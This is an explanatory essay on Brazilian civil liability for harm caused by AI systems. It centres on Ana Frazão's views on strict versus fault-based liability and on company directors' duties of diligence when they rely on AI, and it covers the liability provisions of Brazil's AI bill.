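# Ana Frazão on civil liability for damage caused by AI systems

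## Who Ana Frazão is and how Brazilian law assigns liability

Ana Frazão is a Brazilian jurist who writes on company, competition and technology law. Part of her work on artificial intelligence concerns civil liability, the legal duty to compensate another person for harm, which is separate from criminal or administrative punishment. The question is who must pay, and on what legal ground, when a system that no person directly controls causes harm. For example, a self-driving car with nobody at the wheel may hit a pedestrian, or a credit-scoring program may reject a borrower for reasons that nobody at the bank could state. The victim bears the loss unless a legal rule shifts it to someone else.

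Frazão is a practising lawyer and a professor of civil and commercial law at the University of Brasília (UnB), where she once headed the law faculty, according to the biographical note in *Entrevista com a professora Ana Frazão sobre o uso da inteligência artificial* (2026), an interview that grew out of an event in October 2024. She was a commissioner of CADE, Brazil's competition authority, from 16 August 2012 to 15 August 2015, according to Campos's *Histórico de autoridades do Cade*, the agency's list of office-holders. She writes a column for JOTA, a Brazilian news site on law and politics, and in 2022 she joined the Commission of Jurists, the expert body that the Senate appointed to draft an AI law. She approaches AI through business law. In the interview, she said she was struck by how companies now hand AI systems decisions on hiring, dismissal, investment and pricing that used to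 be the core of management, which she sees as almost a new form of outsourcing.

Frazão and Caitlin Mulholland, another civil-law scholar, edited *Inteligência artificial e direito* (2019), one of the Brazilian collections on AI and law. One part covers the control and regulation of AI, and the other covers the liability of those who create and use it. The liability part opens with a chapter by Gustavo Tepedino and Rodrigo da Guia Silva on the elements of civil liability, followed by Mulholland's chapter on decisions that AI systems make autonomously. In the enlarged second edition, this part also includes Frazão's chapter on company directors who rely on AI.

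When her interviewers asked whether Brazil was in a legislative vacuum while Congress debated its AI bill, Frazão answered that "we can do a lot with what we already have". She said the data protection law and the 1990 Consumer Protection Code (the Consumer Code) would already prevent or remedy many abuses if authorities applied them properly. She still wanted a dedicated law because it would make rights and responsibilities clear. She was speaking about AI regulation in general, not only compensation, but any argument about compensation has to start from the existing rules.

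### Fault, and what a victim has to prove

A claim for compensation has four elements: conduct (an act or an omission), harm, a causal link between the two, and a ground of attribution, meaning the legal reason why this defendant should bear the loss. Suppose a delivery company's driverless van hits a pedestrian and breaks her leg. The conduct is putting the van on the street, the harm is the broken leg, and the causal link is fairly easy to show. The remaining question is why the company should pay, and most of the dispute about AI concerns this last element.

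Liability in Brazil is generally based on fault. Under article 186 of the Civil Code, in the official text from the Câmara dos Deputados (2002), a person commits an unlawful act by violating a right and causing harm through a voluntary act or omission, negligence or imprudence. Lawyers also include lack of skill. The harm may be purely moral, such as humiliation. Article 927 requires whoever commits the unlawful act to repair the harm. The pedestrian therefore has to show what the company did wrong, such as skipping maintenance or ignoring a warning about the van's sensors. If the company took all the care that could be expected of it, the claim fails.

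Judges and legislators found long ago that proving fault was too much to ask of some victims. Gastaldo (2025), in *Responsabilidade civil por danos causados por sistemas de inteligência artificial*, gives the example of the railways, which reached Brazil in 1854. Transport became faster, accidents became more frequent and serious, and the injured knew far less than the operators about what had gone wrong. Gastaldo quotes the civil-law writer Carlos Roberto Gonçalves on how the law adapted. Courts accepted lighter proof of fault and began to penalize the abuse of rights. In some cases the law presumed fault. It also treated more accidents on taxis, buses and trains as breaches of contract, so passengers had to prove only that they had not arrived safely.

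Under presumed fault, liability still depends on fault, but the defendant must prove that it was not at fault. In a standard example, Súmula 341, a summary of settled case law from the Supreme Federal Court, presumed the employer's fault whenever an employee wrongfully caused harm. Articles 932 and 933 of the 2002 Civil Code went further and made employers liable for harm that employees cause in the course of their work or because of it, even when the employer is not at fault, so careful hiring and supervision are no longer a defence. The employee's own conduct must still be wrongful, though. If a human driver runs a red light in the company's van, the company is liable for the driver's mistake, but a driverless van has no employee driving it whose mistake the company could answer for.

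### Liability for risk

Under strict liability, the victim must prove harm and causation but not fault, and the defendant's care is irrelevant. In practice, strict liability can be hard to distinguish from presumed fault, as the railway decree of 1912 illustrates. Gastaldo classes its article 17, on injured travellers, as strict liability, while Gonçalves puts the railway law under presumed fault. The decree refers to presumed fault, but the railway can rebut the presumption only by proving an unavoidable event or the traveller's own fault. It cannot escape liability by showing it was careful, so in effect it is strictly liable.

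Later statutes imposed strict liability for nuclear accidents (1977) and in aviation (1986), and the 1988 Constitution imposed it on the State for harm that its agents cause. The constitutional rule already matters for AI because Brazilian police have arrested innocent people after facial-recognition systems matched them to suspects. Gastaldo cites decisions in which the São Paulo Court of Justice and the Supreme Federal Court held the State strictly liable for arrests over mistaken identity, and infers that the same rule covers software errors. That seems right, because the State is liable for the wrongful arrest, whatever led the officers to make it.

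The broadest rule for private defendants is the activity-risk clause, the sole paragraph of article 927. It imposes strict liability in the cases that statutes specify and whenever the defendant's normal activity, by its nature, creates risk for the rights of others. The Code does not list such activities, so judges decide case by case. Gastaldo sees no difficulty in applying the clause to self-driving cars, but cites no ruling on the point. The clause applies less obviously to other systems. Polla (2025), in *Inteligência artificial e direito*, doubts that the law can treat an injury from a self-driving vehicle like one from a voice assistant, since the software acts differently and the activity carries a different risk. "AI" is therefore probably too broad a category for the clause, and a court would have to look at what the system does and where.

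### Liability for defects

The Consumer Code bases strict liability on a different ground, the defect. Article 12 makes manufacturers, producers, builders and importers liable for harm from defects in their products and from inadequate information about their use and risks. A product is defective when it lacks the safety that people can legitimately expect of it. Judges consider how the supplier presented the product, its reasonably foreseeable uses and risks, and when it entered circulation. A product is not defective merely because a better one has since come on the market. Article 14 applies a similar test to services.

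Much of the burden of proof falls on the supplier. A manufacturer avoids liability only by proving that it did not put the product on the market, that the product was not defective, or that the consumer or a third party was exclusively at fault. The victim does not need to have bought anything, because article 17 protects everyone the accident harms. Gastaldo gives the example of Tesla cars on Autopilot, whose accidents had killed 17 people in the United States by June 2023, according to a press report. Gastaldo argues that in Brazil, article 12 would cover the cars' users and article 17 the pedestrians.

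Article 14 makes an exception for independent professionals such as doctors and lawyers, who are personally liable only if they were at fault. A patient who sues a doctor over a wrong diagnosis therefore has to prove that the doctor was careless or unskilled. In Gastaldo's view, using an AI system in the diagnosis does not by itself change which rule applies, and a doctor or hospital that has to pay may seek to recover the money from the company that sold the machine. The exception does not cover the developer (whoever builds an AI system or places it on the market), so one misdiagnosis can lead to two claims on different grounds.

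Neither kind of strict liability requires fault, but one depends on a defect and the other on a risky activity. If the driverless van's software offered all the safety people could legitimately expect and still failed to recognise the pedestrian in heavy rain, the manufacturer can defend itself under the Consumer Code by proving that there was no defect. The delivery company may still have to pay under the activity-risk clause, which doesn't require a defect, if the court accepts that running driverless vans is risky by nature. Conversely, few people would call translation a dangerous activity, but a translation app that garbles the dosage on a medicine label may well be defective.

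| Ground | What the victim must prove | What the defendant can prove in reply |
|---|---|---|
| Fault-based liability | Conduct, harm, causation and fault | That it took due care, or that something else caused the harm |
| Presumed fault | Conduct, harm and causation | The same, but the burden of proving due care is now its own |
| Strict liability for a defect | Harm, and its causal link to the product or service | No defect, exclusive fault of the consumer or a third party, or that it never supplied the product |
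| Strict liability for a risky activity | Harm, and its causal link to an activity that is risky by nature | An outside cause, such as the victim's exclusive fault |

### Where AI strains these rules

Polla concludes that Brazilian civil law gives adequate answers without a new liability regime if courts interpret it in the new context. AI systems still have features that make the rules harder to apply.

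One is autonomy. In conventional programming, someone designs the steps the program follows to solve a problem. In machine learning, as Polla explains, the algorithm derives patterns from data and performs tasks nobody has explicitly programmed it to do. For example, programmers struggled to write rules for recognizing every way of forming a handwritten letter, but a learning system can work from a large set of labelled images. This autonomy is a problem for fault-based liability, which depends on finding a human decision that went wrong. A recruitment system may reject women because it has picked up a pattern from the company's past hires, even though no one programmed it to do so. Frazão writes that the more common a prejudice is in society, the more likely a machine-learning system is to treat it as a pattern and repeat it.

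Gastaldo replies that the degree of autonomy does not, for now, change the legal classification, because somebody always developed the system or put it to use for some purpose. This answers the claim that nobody is behind the machine, but it helps less with proving fault, since the victim may know which company ran the system and still be unable to identify anything the company should have done differently. The defect test is also hard to apply, because the time a product entered circulation is a much less clear reference point for software that keeps changing after the sale than for a toaster.

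Opacity, the difficulty of finding out how an AI system reached a given output, makes claims harder to prove. Frazão objects that automated decisions about people's access to work, credit or health insurance are often obscure and incomprehensible, so those people cannot contest them in an informed way. If a bank charges a borrower a higher interest rate, the borrower may never learn whether the system relied on a late payment, a postcode or somebody else's data. Under strict liability, the borrower does not have to prove fault but must still prove causation, and the bank or its supplier usually holds the records needed to do so.

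Errors can also stay hidden until after the deadline for bringing a claim. Gastaldo describes the case of Horizon, the accounting software that Fujitsu developed for the British Post Office. Horizon was not an AI system, but its errors were hard for users to see. When the screen froze during a payment, users pressed the enter key again, and the program silently recorded every press as a new payment. Courts convicted more than 900 branch operators of theft and fraud, and 16 years passed before the defect came to light. In Brazil, article 206 of the Civil Code allows three years for a compensation claim. The Consumer Code gives victims of a defect five years, starting only once they know of the harm and who caused it.

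Several parties may also contribute to the damage. Besides the developer, there is usually a deployer, who uses the system in its own activity, and often a separate data supplier. A hospital's diagnostic system may miss a tumour because of the developer's model, another firm's training images, the hospital's settings or the doctor's reading of the result. Where joint and several liability applies, the victim may claim the whole sum from any one of those responsible, who then settle their shares among themselves. But each defendant must first be responsible on some ground, and in the hospital example the grounds differ. The developer is liable for a defect even without fault, while the doctor is liable only for carelessness or lack of skill.

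## Strict or fault-based liability for companies that build or use AI

In 2018, Frazão wrote a JOTA column on algorithms and the civil and punitive liability of companies. She later wrote on opacity with Carlos Goettenauer, and she discussed opacity and the delegation of business decisions in an interview published in 2026. The Spanish version, *Entrevista a la profesora Ana Frazão, sobre parámetros éticos y legales* (2026), contains several premises for an argument that companies should be liable to victims. But in the interview she does not choose between strict and fault-based liability or say how a developer and a deployer should share the cost of a claim.

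### "The algorithm decided"

Frazão notes that some AI systems both decide whom to hire, promote or dismiss and carry out the decision. Her comparison with outsourcing bears on liability because a company chooses to outsource. A shop that lets a system set its prices has likewise chosen how to set them, and it keeps the profits. Saying "the algorithm decided" describes how the company organised its business and doesn't justify leaving the victim to bear the loss. Frazão was discussing management, so applying her comparison to compensation is an inference, though a fairly direct one.

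The comparison doesn't show which kind of liability the company should face. Under Brazilian labour law, for example, a company that outsources work is liable for the wages of the contractor's workers only if the contractor fails to pay them. With AI, nobody has the contractor's role, except perhaps the developer. According to Almeida and Lopes's law-degree thesis, *Responsabilidade civil e inteligência artificial* (2026), most Brazilian scholars reject legal personality for machines.

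Almeida Junior and Reinas (2023), in *Responsabilidade civil de algoritmos*, conclude that when no human is to blame for the harm, the companies that made the machine must pay because of the risk they created. They call this the only solution that fits Brazilian civil law until Congress legislates. "Only" seems too strong, since a company that uses the machine also creates risk.

### Who should bear the cost of opacity

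Frazão objects to opaque automated decisions partly on due process grounds. If opacity already wrongs the person subject to the decision, it would be odd to let the company win in court because nobody can tell how its system works.

Frazão's chapter with Goettenauer, "Black box e o direito face à opacidade algorítmica", appeared in Barbosa, Braga Netto and colleagues (2021), *Direito digital e inteligência artificial*. A black box is a system whose inputs and outputs people can observe but whose workings they cannot follow. The chapter is among the book's introductory ones, before the part on civil liability. Almeida and Lopes credit a 2018 text by Frazão with the point that algorithms follow complex mathematical logic that people often can't immediately understand, which makes their results hard to control and predict. The same sentence also covers whether the programmer, the company or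 the software itself should be liable, but Almeida and Lopes don't mark where Frazão's point ends, so only the first part can safely be attributed to her.

Sometimes a company knows how its system works but won't explain it, and Almeida and Lopes note that companies often invoke trade secrets. A court can then reverse the burden of proof, which the Consumer Code allows when the consumer's account is plausible or the consumer is at a disadvantage. Gilberto Almeida's chapter in the collection that Frazão and Mulholland edited has a section on this remedy.

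In other cases, Oliveira (2026) points out in *Erros de sistemas de IA e a responsabilidade das empresas desenvolvedoras*, even the developers cannot fully explain an output. Reversing the burden of proof is then harsher, because the company may have to prove something it doesn't know. But the victim knows even less and had no say in choosing an opaque system. Oliveira argues that technical complexity cannot by itself keep victims from compensation. That is a good reason to ease the victim's burden, but it doesn't require dropping fault altogether.

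Removing the fault requirement does not remove the need to prove causation. In *A proteção da vítima de danos causados por uma inteligência artificial*, a master's dissertation from Frazão's university, Coutinho (2022) would let courts presume causation when the system is part of a risky activity. Coutinho would also allow the presumption when the harm has many causes, affects varied and indeterminate victims, and spreads over time and space. A biased credit score that costs thousands of borrowers a little each would fit this second case better than a single misdiagnosis.

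### Where fault still matters

Frazão accepts strict liability at least where the Consumer Code already imposes it, since she relies on the Code as one of the laws that protect people from AI now. Her 2019 chapter keeps the fault-based rule for the personal liability of company directors. Many cases involve neither consumers nor directors' personal liability. For example, an employer's recruitment software may wrongly reject an applicant, who is not the employer's customer. Frazão does not address that case in the interview.

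Frazão says that regulation should recognise that AI takes many forms and treat different risks differently. She also thinks that risk depends partly on what a society is willing to accept at a given moment. Applied to compensation, this approach would suggest strict liability for a driverless lorry and perhaps fault-based liability for a playlist generator.

Coutinho likewise denies that AI is always a risky activity, but would still base liability on risk when the victim has trouble proving fault. This is harder to reconcile with the activity-risk clause, which concerns the danger of the activity, because a system can be opaque without being dangerous. Presumed fault addresses the problem of proof more directly, because it shifts the burden of proof without changing the rest of the rule.

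In June 2025 the Supreme Federal Court held that internet platforms may be liable for certain unlawful user posts even without a prior court order to remove them. It ruled out strict liability, but adopted something close to presumed fault for paid or boosted posts and networks of bots. In those cases, platforms are presumed liable unless they prove that they acted diligently and within a reasonable time. Oliveira includes the ruling among the rules to consider for generative AI. Frazão calls platforms an important source of threats to fundamental rights, and worries that disinformation gains a central place online because fear, anger and hatred attract more interaction. She does not apply this concern to compensation for what a recommendation algorithm promotes.

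Critics commonly object that strict liability deters innovation. Almeida and Lopes favour strict liability but also want rules that leave innovation viable. Frazão answers the same objection to regulation. She thinks regulation is the only way to reconcile AI's benefits with fundamental rights, and she has seen little change in the market from ethics codes without legal force. She accepts that the rules must be carefully proportioned.

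As applied to compensation, the objection is partly about money. Suppose a system earns its owner R$1 million a year and causes R$300,000 of harm to other people. Strict liability cuts the profit to R$700,000, and the owner keeps the system running. If the harm is R$1.2 million, the owner withdraws the system. That is a good result if profit measures what the system is worth, but often it doesn't. A scoring model may bring cheaper credit to people whom banks used to refuse, and the developer doesn't receive much of that benefit. The objection is therefore much stronger for systems that do a lot of good for outsiders than for those that mainly benefit their owners.

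Punishing a company needs a different justification from making it compensate a victim. Compensation covers a loss that already exists. If the company does not pay the R$10,000, the victim bears that loss. A fine compensates nobody, so it is usually justified on the grounds that the company deserved it or that it will make companies behave better. Both reasons are weak when the company took every reasonable precaution. Still, whether punishment should require fault is open to debate. Miriam Wimmer's chapter in the Frazão and Mulholland collection starts from culpability in administrative penalties, but includes strict liability among the possible approaches to AI.

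The line between the two is also less clear than it looks, because Almeida and Lopes give civil liability a punitive and a preventive function. Frazão says it is not clear that markets change without the coercive force of law. She does not say whether punishing a company requires fault.

### Developers and deployers

Frazão's comparison with outsourcing points towards liability for the deployer, the company that hands over the decision. A deployer may be unable to inspect a model it has bought, but it can still take precautions. A bank, for example, can run last year's loan applications through the model and compare the scores with who repaid. It can also follow up complaints, or refuse a contract that forbids audits. A small business, such as a corner shop that rents a chatbot, can do much less.

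These differences matter only under fault-based liability, where a court asks what care it could expect from the particular company. Under strict liability, the case against the deployer has to rest on its choice to use the system and its profit from doing so. Almeida and Lopes report that Chiara Spadaccini de Teffé and Filipe Medon take roughly this view, holding that a company that uses predictive models for credit or hiring takes on risks and must answer for the harm. Almeida and Lopes themselves stress control over development and maintenance, which favors holding the developer liable.

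A victim can accept both arguments and sue both companies. Neither argument includes a method for dividing the cost between the companies afterwards, and Frazão offers none in the interview. The Commission of Jurists held a separate panel on liability regimes on 13 May 2022, according to its minutes (Senado Federal, 2022).

### Dangers nobody could have known

Some harms come from dangers that science could not have detected when the product went on the market. Lawyers call liability for these harms development risk. Fault-based liability cannot cover them, because it is not careless to miss a danger that no one could have known about. In a 2019 chapter of the collection she edited with Frazão, Mulholland applies development risk to harm from autonomous AI and discusses it alongside the injustice of the harm and social solidarity.

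Coutinho explains that solidarity puts repairing the victim's loss ahead of punishing whoever caused it, and is meant to avoid placing the whole cost on one person. On this view, an unknowable danger is a poor reason to leave the loss with the victim, who could not have known of it either and did not profit from the product.

Both sides can find support in the Consumer Code. None of the manufacturer's listed defences covers unknowable dangers, which favours liability. But a developer may reply that, under the defect test, people could expect only as much safety as knowledge at launch allowed. In practice, an insurer cannot easily set a price for a danger nobody has identified. Tula Wesendonck's chapter in Barbosa and colleagues compares Brazilian law on this point with the proposals then under discussion in the European Union.

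Many AI errors are foreseeable in kind, so they are not development risks. The developer of a scoring model can expect it to wrongly refuse some applicants, even though nobody can predict which ones. Frazão notes that learning systems repeat common prejudices and that generative models work with probability instead of truth. A developer who knows this cannot call a discriminatory score or an invented fact unforeseeable merely because the particular output was a surprise.

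In cases of real uncertainty, Frazão invokes the precautionary principle, under which a lack of conclusive evidence does not justify inaction. She uses it to defend regulation before harm occurs, but it does not settle who pays for the harm that regulation fails to prevent.

### A wrongly refused loan

Suppose a lender buys a scoring model that confuses an applicant with a namesake who defaulted. The lender refuses the loan, and the applicant borrows elsewhere at a higher rate and loses R$10,000. The developer's share of the responsibility is 70% and the lender's is 30%. Suppose also that the applicant can prove the error, the loss and the causal link, and that any company liable to the applicant owes the full sum. The amount the applicant can claim from the lender then depends on the rule and on the evidence of the lender's care:

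| Rule | Evidence shows the lender was careless | Evidence is unclear | Evidence shows the lender took due care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault-based liability | R$10,000 | R$0 | R$0 |
| Presumed fault | R$10,000 | R$10,000 | R$0 |
| Strict liability | R$10,000 | R$10,000 | R$10,000 |

Presuming fault instead of requiring the victim to prove it changes the result only when the evidence is unclear, but such cases are more common when AI systems are opaque. Strict liability also helps a loan applicant when the lender tested the model, followed up on complaints and still made a mistake.

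Brazilian courts already have a rule for part of this example. In 2014 the Superior Court of Justice held in Theme 710 that credit scoring is lawful, but that those involved may be strictly, jointly and severally liable for moral harm when a wrongful refusal results from incorrect or outdated data. The court relied on article 16 of the credit-register law of 2011, which also covers financial loss. The rule fits a refusal based on a namesake's default, which is plainly incorrect data, but it fits less well if all the data are right and the model gives them the wrong weight. Edson Alves da Cruz and Juliana Gerent want courts to reread Theme 710 with such operational problems in mind, according to a summary from CONPEDI, Brazil's national council for legal research and graduate study. They would keep scoring lawful in principle and have judges rigorously examine how companies use it.

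Suppose the developer is insolvent and can pay nothing. Under joint and several liability, the applicant still recovers R$10,000 from the lender, which must absorb the R$7,000 it would normally reclaim from the developer. If each company pays only its own share, the applicant recovers R$3,000 and is left R$7,000 short.

The lender seems the better party to carry this risk. It chose the developer and could have checked its finances or asked for proof of insurance, while the applicant may never have heard of the developer. But the lender pays the whole sum despite having only 30% of the responsibility, which could be a heavy burden for a small firm. Joint and several liability also doesn't help the applicant if the lender isn't liable. Under a fault-based rule, a careful lender pays nothing, and because the developer is insolvent, the applicant loses the full R$10,000.

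In the Frazão and Mulholland collection, Luciana Pedroso Xavier and Mayara Guibor Spaler propose a segregated pool of assets as another remedy for damage that AI systems cause. If the developer had set aside R$7,000 out of reach of its other creditors, an applicant with valid claims against both companies would recover the full R$10,000 even if each company paid only its share.

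## When company directors rely on AI

A lender that has paid R$10,000 to a wrongly refused loan applicant may want to recover the money from the director who approved the scoring model. Frazão wrote a chapter on this kind of claim, whose title translates as "Civil liability of company directors for decisions made on the basis of artificial intelligence systems". It appeared in the 2019 edition of the Frazão and Mulholland collection, and the second edition keeps its title and headings. "Directors" includes executive officers as well as board members, because Brazilian company law uses *administradores* for both.

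The lender may owe the applicant compensation even if nobody was careless, but a director owes the lender nothing unless that director was at fault. The lender may therefore pay the R$10,000 and be unable to recover it from any director.

When a director breaches a duty, the claim normally belongs to the company. Santos quotes the commercial-law writer Fábio Ulhoa Coelho in *Governança algorítmica e a responsabilidade civil dos administradores perante as sociedades empresárias*, who notes that such a breach can harm investors or trading partners but usually harms the company. According to Galvão (2023), in *Inteligência artificial, discriminação algorítmica e o dever de diligência dos administradores*, Frazão considers directors also liable to third parties, jointly and severally with the company, if they acted with intent or fault, or broke the law or the company's bylaws.

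### What the Companies Act requires

The Companies Act (Law 6.404/1976) governs Brazilian corporations. Article 153 requires directors to take the care that an active and honest person usually takes in running their own business. The Civil Code has a very similar rule, which can also apply to limited companies.

Under article 158, directors are personally liable for losses they cause through fault or intent, or by breaking the law or the bylaws, but not for regular acts of management. Article 159, paragraph 6, lets a judge excuse a director who acted in good faith and in the company's interest.

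Frazão treats diligence as a duty about conduct, not results, so a large loss doesn't prove a breach. The court has to ask whether the director could have acted more carefully. In a passage that Santos quotes, she adds that nobody can list in advance everything the duty requires, especially since running a business involves taking risks.

This is also why strict liability would fit directors badly. The company takes the business risk and keeps most of the profit. Santos, citing Frazão among others, thinks it would be wrong to transfer that risk to the director.

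### Whose decision it is

In this chapter too, Frazão treats the use of AI as a form of delegation. In a passage that Galvão quotes, she attributes the system's decisions to the director even when the process is fully automated, because the director adopts the results by endorsing them. She concludes that AI doesn't change the legal treatment of directors at all.

This determines only whose decision it was. It does not make the director strictly liable for the machine's mistakes, because the company must still show that the director was at fault. If a pricing system sells a month's stock too cheaply, the director pays only if he or she was careless, for example by never checking the prices.

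Frazão's reasoning works best when a director sees a recommendation and approves it, and less well when a system makes thousands of decisions a day that no director sees. Maria Cristina Borrasca Felisberto, whose work Galvão also discusses, applies the duty of diligence to the choice of which tasks to delegate and with what precautions, rather than to the system's own decisions. Her approach seems to describe full automation better, though in practice both approaches examine much the same conduct.

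Frazão also argues that directors breach their duty of diligence if they leave the whole process to a system that can harm the company, its members or outsiders, without any human control, follow-up or intervention. She considers it even worse for directors to hand over management itself, whether formally or informally.

### Where a director can go wrong

Two of the chapter's headings refer to fault in choosing the technology and fault in failing to monitor it or misusing it. Lawyers traditionally used the same two categories for employers who hired or supervised their workers badly. Directors can still defend themselves by showing that they took care, though employers no longer can.

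Frazão accepts that directors may rely on experts when choosing an AI system, but they remain responsible for the choice and for assessing whether the system is reliable. Galvão adds conditions drawn from company-law writing and decisions of the CVM, Brazil's securities regulator. The adviser must have recognised experience, act in good faith and receive all the relevant information, and the director must check the advice before following it. A supplier's accuracy figures would be weak support under this test, because the supplier wants to make the sale.

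**Understanding its limits.** Frazão argues that directors must assess a system's accuracy and robustness even when it is opaque. She says black boxes call for other safeguards, such as audits and clear information about what the system can do. Felisberto does not expect directors to understand the data processing in depth unless the company's business is developing AI, but says they must know what technology they are using and how it will use the data. These demands are compatible, because people can test a system's accuracy without knowing how it works.

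A system can also be reliable for one purpose but not another. Galvão cites COMPAS, an American program for estimating the risk of reoffending in bail decisions, which judges later used in sentencing. A director who buys a tool for forecasting sales and uses it to decide which shops to close could make a similar mistake.

**Checking the data.** Frazão wants some check on whether the data are true, accurate and relevant to the purpose, and on whether the program processes them reliably, even when the company treats its system as a trade secret. Felisberto would also have directors look into where the data came from. Frazão points out that judging a person by statistics, even correct ones, means applying general criteria and ignoring what is particular to that person, so the company needs a way to correct the results.

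Frazão writes, in a passage that Santos quotes, that "it is not enough to be diligent in choosing the system". Directors must also keep monitoring how it performs. A learning system may change its criteria over time. Frazão calls for periodic tests, above all for unlawful or discriminatory results, as part of a compliance programme with audits and channels for reporting problems. How much supervision a company needs depends on its size, its activity and the risk. Santos adds a duty to keep records of why the company chose the system and how it works.

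The general duty Frazão describes, to act on adequate information, also applies when directors decide what to do with an AI system's output. Galvão, writing about warning signs in general, says that directors must investigate them but may then go ahead. A director who has looked into the matter may therefore disagree with the system, or with the experts who doubt it.

### Should courts second-guess directors?

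The main objection to holding directors liable is that judges see the decision only after it has gone wrong. Suppose a project costs R$50 million and has an 80% chance of bringing in R$80 million and a 20% chance of bringing in nothing. Its average profit is R$14 million, so a company that can absorb the possible loss has good reason to go ahead. A director who had to cover the R$50 million personally would refuse. American courts address this problem with the business judgment rule, which protects honest business decisions from review, and Brazilian writers usually find its equivalent in article 159, paragraph 6.

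The usual reply is that the protection covers only informed decisions. But the paragraph mentions just good faith and the company's interest. Read literally, it could excuse an honest director who approved a purchase without reading anything. Maria Eduarda Ferreira Piccoli and Oksandro Osdival Gonçalves, whom Galvão cites, avoid this result by making diligence a condition of the protection. They seem right, since otherwise article 153 would require little more than honesty.

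Alexandre Couto Silva, another writer in Galvão's survey, argues that deciding how much information is enough is a business decision, because information costs money. This is sensible for small or reversible choices. But if a director could defend any failure to examine an AI system as a judgment about costs, the condition that directors be informed would have no effect. The director should at least have considered what to check and had a reason for not checking more.

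Galvão's account of the Petrobras cases, which the CVM finished judging in 2020, shows how far the protection can extend. The cases concerned penalties rather than compensation, but they depended on the same duty of diligence. One was about the Abreu e Lima refinery, whose expected cost had risen from US$4.1 billion to US$13.3 billion. In September 2009, an internal document estimated the project's net present value (its expected future income minus its costs, in today's money) at minus US$3.07 billion. Petrobras then changed some of the assumptions, which raised the value to US$76 million, and the executives approved the construction phase in November.

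The CVM's rapporteur found that the executives had breached their duty by speeding up work despite warnings from auditors and technical staff. He also criticised the lack of a record of considered debate. The majority disagreed. Gustavo Machado Gonzales and Flavia Perlingeiro reasoned that missing minutes don't prove nobody discussed the warnings. Without proof of bad faith or of a failure to reflect, they would not review the decision in hindsight.

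Galvão suspects that the case might end differently today because compliance practices have developed since then. A director who uses AI can keep changing the model's inputs until it recommends a purchase, much as Petrobras's new assumptions turned a loss into a gain. Under the majority's approach, the company would struggle to prove fault unless someone had recorded why the inputs changed.

Many cases may therefore depend on who bears the burden of proof. Santos argues for presumed fault, but draws on Portugal's company code, which expressly puts the burden on directors. Santos also says that Brazilian legislation does not address the protection of business decisions, overlooking article 159, paragraph 6. Silva argues that whoever challenges an informed decision must prove that the directors acted carelessly or in inexcusable ignorance. This view fits the Petrobras decisions better, but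 it makes claims harder to prove when the directors kept few records.

### Two directors

Marta runs a supermarket chain. An AI system recommends buying a regional rival for R$40 million, and she approves the deal within a week without asking what data the system used. The rival turns out to owe R$15 million in taxes, a debt its accounts would have shown. Diniz explains in *Ensaios sobre o uso da inteligência artificial em operações de M&A* that examining a target company can take months because buyers need to go through its contracts, documents and finances. Marta did not do that work or check whether the system had done it properly.

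On Frazão's argument, the purchase is Marta's decision, and she was at fault in how she made it. Her good faith should not protect her from liability, because she was not informed. The chain would still have to prove that her carelessness caused the loss. If the rival had hidden the debt behind forged accounts that no reasonable examination could have exposed, a careful director would have bought the company too. If the purchase had made money, there would be no loss to claim, even though Marta had been just as careless.

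Paulo runs a coffee exporter that expects to receive US$10 million from customers abroad. A well-tested AI system recommends fixing the exchange rate now. Over three years, its advice has been better than the company's own judgment in eight cases out of ten. Paulo declines, the dollar falls by R$0.40, and the company receives R$4 million less than if he had followed the advice.

Frazão's argument is about relying on AI, so applying it to a director who rejects AI advice is an inference from her general view of diligence. If Paulo read the recommendation, discussed it with his finance team and noticed that the tests didn't include an election year, he made an informed decision that went wrong and should not have to pay. If he threw the recommendation away unread because he distrusts computers, his position is much closer to Marta's. The system's good record counts against him in that case,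 because he ignored useful evidence without a good reason.

It would be a mistake to treat following a tested system as safe and rejecting it as careless, because directors would then follow it every time, including in the two cases out of ten where their own judgment was better. That would come close to the complete transfer of decisions that Frazão rejects.

### What recent writing asks of boards

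Recent Brazilian writing mostly applies directors' existing duties to AI instead of proposing a new kind of liability. The law firm BMA notes that Brazil has no company-law framework specific to AI, and argues that using AI increases directors' responsibility. Frazão's position differs slightly because she keeps the same legal test. The two views are easy to reconcile if "more responsibility" means directors have more to check, but not if it means courts should excuse fewer honest mistakes.

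Clarice Coimbra's paper in CONPEDI's *Direito, governança e novas tecnologias IV* (2026) is about the boards of listed companies. It starts from the philosopher Luciano Floridi's recommendation that boards take responsibility for the ethical implications of their companies' AI. Floridi suggests training board members or setting up an ethics committee with powers of internal audit. Coimbra argues that this fits Brazilian law because article 142 of the Companies Act already makes the board responsible for setting the company's general direction and supervising its executives, and that the duties of diligence, loyalty and information would provide the rest of the legal basis.

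Coimbra nevertheless wants the CVM or Congress to regulate the board's role. Even if the existing duties are sufficient, a new rule could tell boards what to do before anything goes wrong, whereas article 153 leaves much of that to a later judgment. But boards may set up a committee simply to comply. Under Frazão's approach, a company's organisation has to match its size and risk. A large bank that scores millions of borrowers may well need an ethics committee, while a small exporter with one forecasting tool may need only someone competent to test it regularly.

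## Liability rules in Brazil's AI bill

Congress has debated a general AI law since 2019, and its liability rule has had three main versions. The first preferred fault-based liability. The second, from the Commission of Jurists on which Frazão served, divided AI systems by risk. The third, which the Senate passed in December 2024, mostly has judges apply the Civil Code and the Consumer Code.

### A preference for fault

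The Chamber of Deputies passed Bill 21/2020 in 2021. Article 6, item VI, required the rules on liability for those who develop and operate AI systems to follow the fault-based model, with exceptions for consumer claims and for the State. In February 2022 the president of the Senate appointed the Commission of Jurists to prepare a single text to replace this bill and two others. The commission had 18 members, with the judge Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva as chair and Laura Schertel Mendes as rapporteur.

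All four civil-liability specialists whom the Commission invited to its hearing of 13 May 2022 rejected the preference for fault, according to the official transcript, Senado Federal's *Notas Taquigráficas* (2022). Caitlin Mulholland objected that a fault rule would require the victim to identify a developer's careless conduct inside an opaque system. Anderson Schreiber, a professor at the State University of Rio de Janeiro, argued that if Brazilian law had any preference, it was for strict liability, given the activity-risk clause and the Consumer Code. Gisela Sampaio, of the law firm BMA, added that Brazilian courts surely decide more strict-liability cases than fault cases because consumer claims are so common.

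Nelson Rosenvald, of the Brazilian Institute for Civil Liability Studies, thought the term "fault-based liability" was too vague. Some lawyers take it to mean carelessness and others the breach of a legal duty, and the bill did not settle whether the law could presume fault. He also argued that the activity-risk clause applies to any activity that can cause many harms or serious ones, even if the activity is not dangerous, and so covers discrimination by an AI system.

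### Should an AI law deal with liability at all?

The specialists didn't want to replace one general rule with another. Schreiber compared a single regime for AI to a single regime for every medical technique. He argued that harm comes from the activity in which someone uses the tool.

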